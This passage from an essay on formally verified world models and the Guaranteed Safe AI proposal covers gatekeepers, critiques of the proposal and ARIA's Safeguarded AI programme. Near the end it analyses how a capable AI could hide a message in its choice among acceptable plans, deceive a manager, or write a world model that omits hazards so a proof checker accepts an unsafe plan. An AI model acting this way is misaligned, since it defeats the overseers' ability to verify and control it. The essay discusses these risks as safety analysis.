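| Data needed | Enough to set the parameters and test the equations | Usually much more; for the cart alone, counting takes about 32 billion samples to guarantee a nearly optimal policy |
| Behaviour outside known conditions | Correct if the same equations still hold; wrong if a neglected factor starts to matter | Unpredictable; a new background colour can be enough to cause failure |
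| Auditability | Experts can read and dispute each assumption | Most assumptions are implicit in the data and weights |
| Cost of verification | Expert work on the proof, and heavy computation if a large table needs checking | Practical only for small models; the error bound is a separate and often harder problem |
| Coverage of the world | Only what engineers can describe in equations or rules | Anything that the sensors record often enough, such as sweets spilling from a bag |
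| Upkeep | Engineers revise the equations and repair the proof | Engineers collect new data, retrain, and repeat the tests and error estimates |

*Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models* (Hunt, 2024) also argues that symbolic models are easier to verify and need less data than neural ones. Auditability matters most when a model is wrong. The ACAS X developers could trace a bad advisory to the timing estimate and fix that component. If a learned model predicts that a wet floor is dry, engineers can add images of wet floors and retrain it, but the new version may have errors elsewhere.

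Safety engineers also need to know when a model stops being valid. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that learned models usually don't represent operating limits or uncertainty bounds explicitly. A car validated for clear weather needs to detect when visibility has become too poor and determine what speed is then safe. An engineered model makes this easier only if its designers wrote down the conditions under which it holds. For example, the ACAS X proofs include explicit assumptions about straight flight, which a monitor could check during an encounter.

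Engineered models may become easier to maintain. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry a proof over when engineers rewrite a hybrid program. In its ACAS X example, it transfers the safety theorem from a formula that is convenient for proofs to an equivalent one that a computer can evaluate quickly. The method helps when the model's meaning stays the same. If new aircraft climb more slowly than the old ones, engineers also have to measure the difference.

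### Between equations and networks

Engineers don't have to choose one kind of model for everything. They can write the physics they know and train a network to predict what is left over:

next state = f(s, a) + r(s, a)

Here f contains the engineers' equations and r is the learned correction, or residual. If the size of r has a fixed limit, a verifier can treat it as a disturbance and ignore the network's internal structure. Suppose the cart's equations predict that braking lowers its speed by 0.2 metres per second in each 0.1-second step, and the correction can change this by at most 0.05. In the worst case the cart brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so from 2 metres per second it needs 1.33 metres to stop instead of 1. A proof based on this worst case holds for a correction network of any size. But if braking on a wet floor lowers the speed by only 0.1 per step, the cart's real behaviour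 is outside the range the model allows and the proof doesn't apply.

VELM goes further and learns the formulas themselves, though only for small control tasks so far.

For camera images, engineers can try to give the latent variables a physical meaning. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that reachability analysis can't provide physical guarantees if nobody knows which latent values correspond to a position or speed. They propose separate parts of the latent state for the agent's own motion, its interactions with others, and the remaining visual detail. Where exact measurements exist, training can match the latent variables to them directly. Otherwise, rough labels may help, such as "the cart is between 2 and 3 metres from the shelf". Training can also penalise

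‖p(t) − 2p(t+1) + p(t+2)‖²

where p is the predicted position. This quantity is zero for motion at constant speed and large when the position jumps about, so the penalty favours smooth paths. It would also discourage the model from predicting a real collision accurately, since a crash changes the speed abruptly. Peper and colleagues tested the principles on two benchmarks, but found no existing architecture whose state and dynamics were both fully interpretable.

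A language model can also write the world model as a program. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented WorldCoder in 2024. Its agent explores an environment while a language model writes and revises a Python program to match what the agent observes. They tested it on grid worlds and simple household-style planning tasks. Code World Models, by Nicola Dainese and colleagues in the same year, uses tree search to choose which draft program the language model should extend or repair. Its benchmark contains 18 environments. PoE-World, from 2025, combines many small programs that each predict one aspect of the next state. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations.

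The evidence for these three systems is their agreement with observed transitions and their success at tasks. None comes with a proof that its programs match the environment or that an agent using them is safe. Small grid worlds would be easy to check exhaustively, but a model checker can't analyse arbitrary Python code. Delgrange's proposal to have the language model write programs in the checker's own language would avoid this problem.

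A program can also fit all the data for the wrong reason. Suppose the cart has slipped only on wet patches and only during night shifts, because the cleaners mop at night. A program that predicts slipping "at night" fits the recordings as well as one that predicts it "on wet floors". An engineer can spot this mistake by reading the program, but not by reading a network's weights, and can then test the prediction by driving the cart over a wet patch during the day.

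## Could such guarantees cover general-purpose agents in the open world?

The cart's job is narrow enough for engineers to list most of what matters for it. A general-purpose agent that ran the whole warehouse would also write to suppliers, negotiate prices, plan staff rotas and install software, and nobody could list in advance everything its actions might affect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should still have to supply quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems above some level of risk, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already do. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

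### Three components, in several grades

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, as in ordinary verification. The definition adds the very demanding requirement that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, over-approximating where feasible.

The AI can propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the plan is carried out. This works like a shield, except that the untrusted AI does the hard part of the proof. Because the gatekeeper doesn't have to analyse the AI itself, this approach answers the common objection that nobody can reason about the weights of a large network, a point that defenders of the proposal accept.

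Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0); a trained black-box simulator (1) | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics (4); no model, because the proof covers all possible worlds (5) |
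| Specification (0–7) | None (0); a panel of human judges (1); plain language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3); logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee (0); increasingly thorough tests (1–5) | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Tests with known coverage after a finite time (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

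"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. A sound verifier paired with a black-box simulator proves something only about the simulator, and most latent world models that agents learn from images are black-box simulators. Grading handwritten models at 4 or 5 looks too generous. Engineers wrote the ACAS X model by hand, but nobody derived its probabilities for pilots' manoeuvres from the laws of physics.

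A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to find the one correct model. In the Bayesian version of their proposal, a program estimates how probable each candidate model is, given the data, and the verifier takes all the candidates into account. Suppose the data make a dry floor 90% likely, a damp floor 9% and an oily floor 1%, and the verifier finds collision risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% for a planned shift. The average risk is 0.12%, and the oily floor accounts for 85% of it, although the floor is almost certainly not oily. The guarantee therefore depends on getting the small probabilities of bad models right, and those are the hardest to estimate. A hazard missing from every candidate adds nothing to the computed risk, however dangerous it is,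 which is the realizability problem again.

The guarantee for a single uncertain model uses the same formula as VELM's, in which a chance ε of a model error at each step compounds over the run. An agent that acts once a second takes 31.5 million steps in a year, so a 99% guarantee for that year needs an ε of about three in ten billion. Engineers would need about 300 years' worth of test steps without a model error to support that figure using the rule of three.

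One suggested remedy is to license the agent for a short period and verify it again before each renewal, since proofs over short periods are easier to find. But the risks still add up across periods unless the engineers discover and correct the model's errors between renewals.

The more promising way to model people is an over-approximate model, which allows each person a set of behaviours without giving them probabilities. For the cart, the set could be "a worker walks at up to 2 metres per second in any direction". At full speed the cart needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop, and a worker can cover 2 metres in that second, so the cart must start braking when a worker is 3 metres away. To pass someone at a distance of 1 metre, it has to slow to about 0.8 metres per second, or 0.3 metres per second if the model also allows for workers who run at 6 metres per second. These figures treat contact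 with a stationary cart as harmless. The cart remains useful, and the proof doesn't depend on why workers walk where they do.

### People and biology

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the AI threats people worry about most, such as engineered viruses and mass deception, involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with 2 billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its harm.

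Defenders reply that a safety proof can rule out infection without predicting the course of an illness, because it only has to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. If the virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of protein on their surface, there are 30,000 pairs to check, each within a tiny patch of membrane. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, since those have to enter cells too.

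This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But it doesn't yet offer a way to get a proof, because someone would have to bound the error in each of those 30,000 predictions, and a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin. In a cruder design that avoids the biology, a safety board lists the permitted sequences, and engineers prove only that the synthesis machine won't make any others. They have some hope of verifying this because it is a property of a machine, but the proof doesn't cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

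A model can bound a worker's movement because people have a top speed, but there is no comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a message. A cautious model would have to allow almost any reaction, so it couldn't certify any message as safe to send. A critic raised this central problem by asking how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Defenders of the approach already concede that natural language is too open for it and that it isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and other areas with well-understood science, and hope to achieve breadth by repeating the process in many such areas.

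Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the proposal, complains that its advocates talk about closed domains when they discuss feasibility and about powerful general AI when they discuss importance. The concession about chatbots largely supports his complaint. The best reply is that the AI could be general while its contact with the world stays narrow. People would give it formal problems and accept only solutions with proofs. Even then, a capable AI might hide a message in its choice of solution. If a delivery problem has 1,000 acceptable plans, the choice between them can carry about 10 bits. Requiring a unique solution cuts this to one bit, because the AI can then only give the answer or withhold it. But proving that a plan is the only solution may be much harder than proving that it is acceptable. A system like this could be very useful, but it would not do open-ended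 work such as answering the warehouse's emails.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor such as ModelPlex checks whether it still is.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general argument for optimism. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, they reason, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support, since it shows that a world model can be extracted from a competent agent. But a harmful AI needs a model that is accurate for only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might propose. People also have to be able to audit the model used in the proof, and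 a dangerous AI's own model needn't be auditable.

### Starting conditions that nobody can measure

A simulation needs measurements of the system's initial state, even if its equations are perfect. Dickson cites a project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He concludes that such measurements won't be available for most AI threats.

Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, answers that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system's behaviour, and mentions the harmonic oscillator. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

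m·x″ = −k·x

where x is its distance from the resting position and x″ its acceleration. The total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so the distance can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the mass always stays within 10 centimetres. The engineer doesn't need to know the mass's initial position or speed, only that the energy was no more than 1 joule.

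Omohundro is right that safety proofs don't need exact measurements. Barrier certificates rely on the same principle, since they cover a whole region of starting states at once. The remaining objection is that someone has to find a quantity with a provable limit. Physics provides one for springs, but nobody knows of one for an immune response or an election campaign.

### Specifications that nobody can write

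Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will put its answer in a speech, a private email or a post. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about "harmful" advice. Whether advice harms anyone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable planner optimises against it. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different reward functions.

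Defenders of such guarantees suggest several ways to weaken the specification. It can forbid certain states instead of describing everything people value. It can also require only that a backup controller be able to recover the system, so that the verifier needs to check only a step or two ahead. This recovery requirement suits the cart, which can brake, but not the agent that runs the warehouse, because no controller can take back an email that a supplier has read or a password that has leaked.

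They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to this one. That is true, and writing the statement down lets other people criticise it. But this reply doesn't help much with a proposal whose main attraction is the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only what is in the statement.

Specifications for machines and software are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location or can be switched off remotely. Omohundro adds that such hardware could put hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. Replying to Dickson, he argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This seems the strongest of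 the replies, although it applies only to the parts of the world that engineers can design.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the main funded attempt to put the proposal into practice. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple designed and directed the programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build tools for modelling and proof, train AI systems to use them, and apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. Successful demonstrations were supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

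In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought the skills the programme wanted to pay for would mostly develop without its help, and that it would probably have chosen no team. The £18 million set aside for this part went to the tools.

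ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It says AI progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. If a warehouse company can get an equally capable agent without a gatekeeper, a proof about the restricted agent does not protect anyone from the unrestricted one. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

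ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested guarantees for physical systems for reasons related to the speed of AI progress, so its decisions aren't evidence that such guarantees are impossible. First-phase projects were allowed to finish. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Still, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. The next demonstrations will mostly concern code, and the programme ends in 2027.

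Cybersecurity suits the method because people designed computers to follow rules. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. The components held up against teams of professional attackers, even in a helicopter with people on board. ARIA's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its 2026 funding call has one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that attack them. The attackers are useful because they may find routes of attack that the builders' model leaves out.

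Verified software could also confine a general-purpose agent, whatever the size of its network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that securing even just the parts that people can define formally leaves an agent much less to exploit. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Neither topic covers how an agent uses the access it has been given.

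For the warehouse agent, engineers could try to prove that no payment above £500 leaves the company without a manager's signature, and that no command reaches a cart except through its shield. They couldn't prove that the agent tells the manager the truth when it asks for the signature. Hardware can also fail, and attackers have broken into verified systems by interfering with the physical memory. Dickson points out that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, by one estimate. He also worries about how customers can know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-evident hardware, and Ammann's thesis lists the problem as unsolved.

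### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. In November, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and outside mathematicians confirmed every step with proof-checking software, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, connects the OpenAI result with a race to use AI to verify ordinary software. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand. Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, has co-founded a company that aims to do it in hours or days.

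Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because a checker that can be just a few hundred lines of code accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. AI theorem proving was the part of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal that depended most on future progress, and that progress has come quickly. Finding barrier functions, proving hybrid programs safe and repairing a proof after an engineer changes the model should all take much less work. Dickson accepted that AI would help with theorem proving but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications.

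He is still half right about models, because AI makes them easier to write, but gathering evidence that they match the world takes about as much work as before. An AI can read the engineering literature, write a model of the warehouse in an afternoon and write a second one by a different method to compare it with. Such a comparison exposed the timing error in ACAS X. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about numbers, so a proof of it needs no measurements, but someone has to drive a cart on a wet floor to learn how far it slides. Better provers also don't reduce the three million collision-free shifts needed to support a one-in-a-million limit by testing.

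Specifications fall somewhere in between. An AI could look for absurd ways to satisfy a rule, and would quickly find that a cart can avoid entering occupied cells by staying parked. It could also draft ten versions of the rule and, for each pair, show the manager a case where the two give different results. People still have to choose, and Metz notes that even verified applications can behave in ways their designers didn't foresee. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows, and the programme now funds tools that help people audit both.

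Making proofs easier to produce also increases the risk that a prover will exploit contradictory assumptions. Suppose one file in the warehouse model contains the assumption that workers never come within 2 metres of a moving cart, while another includes a worker who steps out 1 metre in front of one. From this contradiction, a prover can derive any statement, including "the cart never hits anyone", and the checker will accept the proof because it is logically valid. A human team might never notice the conflict, but a powerful proof search is likely to find it, much as a planner finds the favourable errors in a world model. Engineers can guard against this by asking for one complete example of a shift that satisfies all the assumptions, since no such example exists if they conflict.

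That test catches contradictions but not omissions. Ammann's thesis says that AI agents should speed up this work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but leaves open how much they can contribute, which depends on how aligned and reliable they are. An AI that writes only proofs can safely be unreliable. But if it also writes the world model, it can leave out the forklifts, and the checker will accept a proof that the shortcut is safe.
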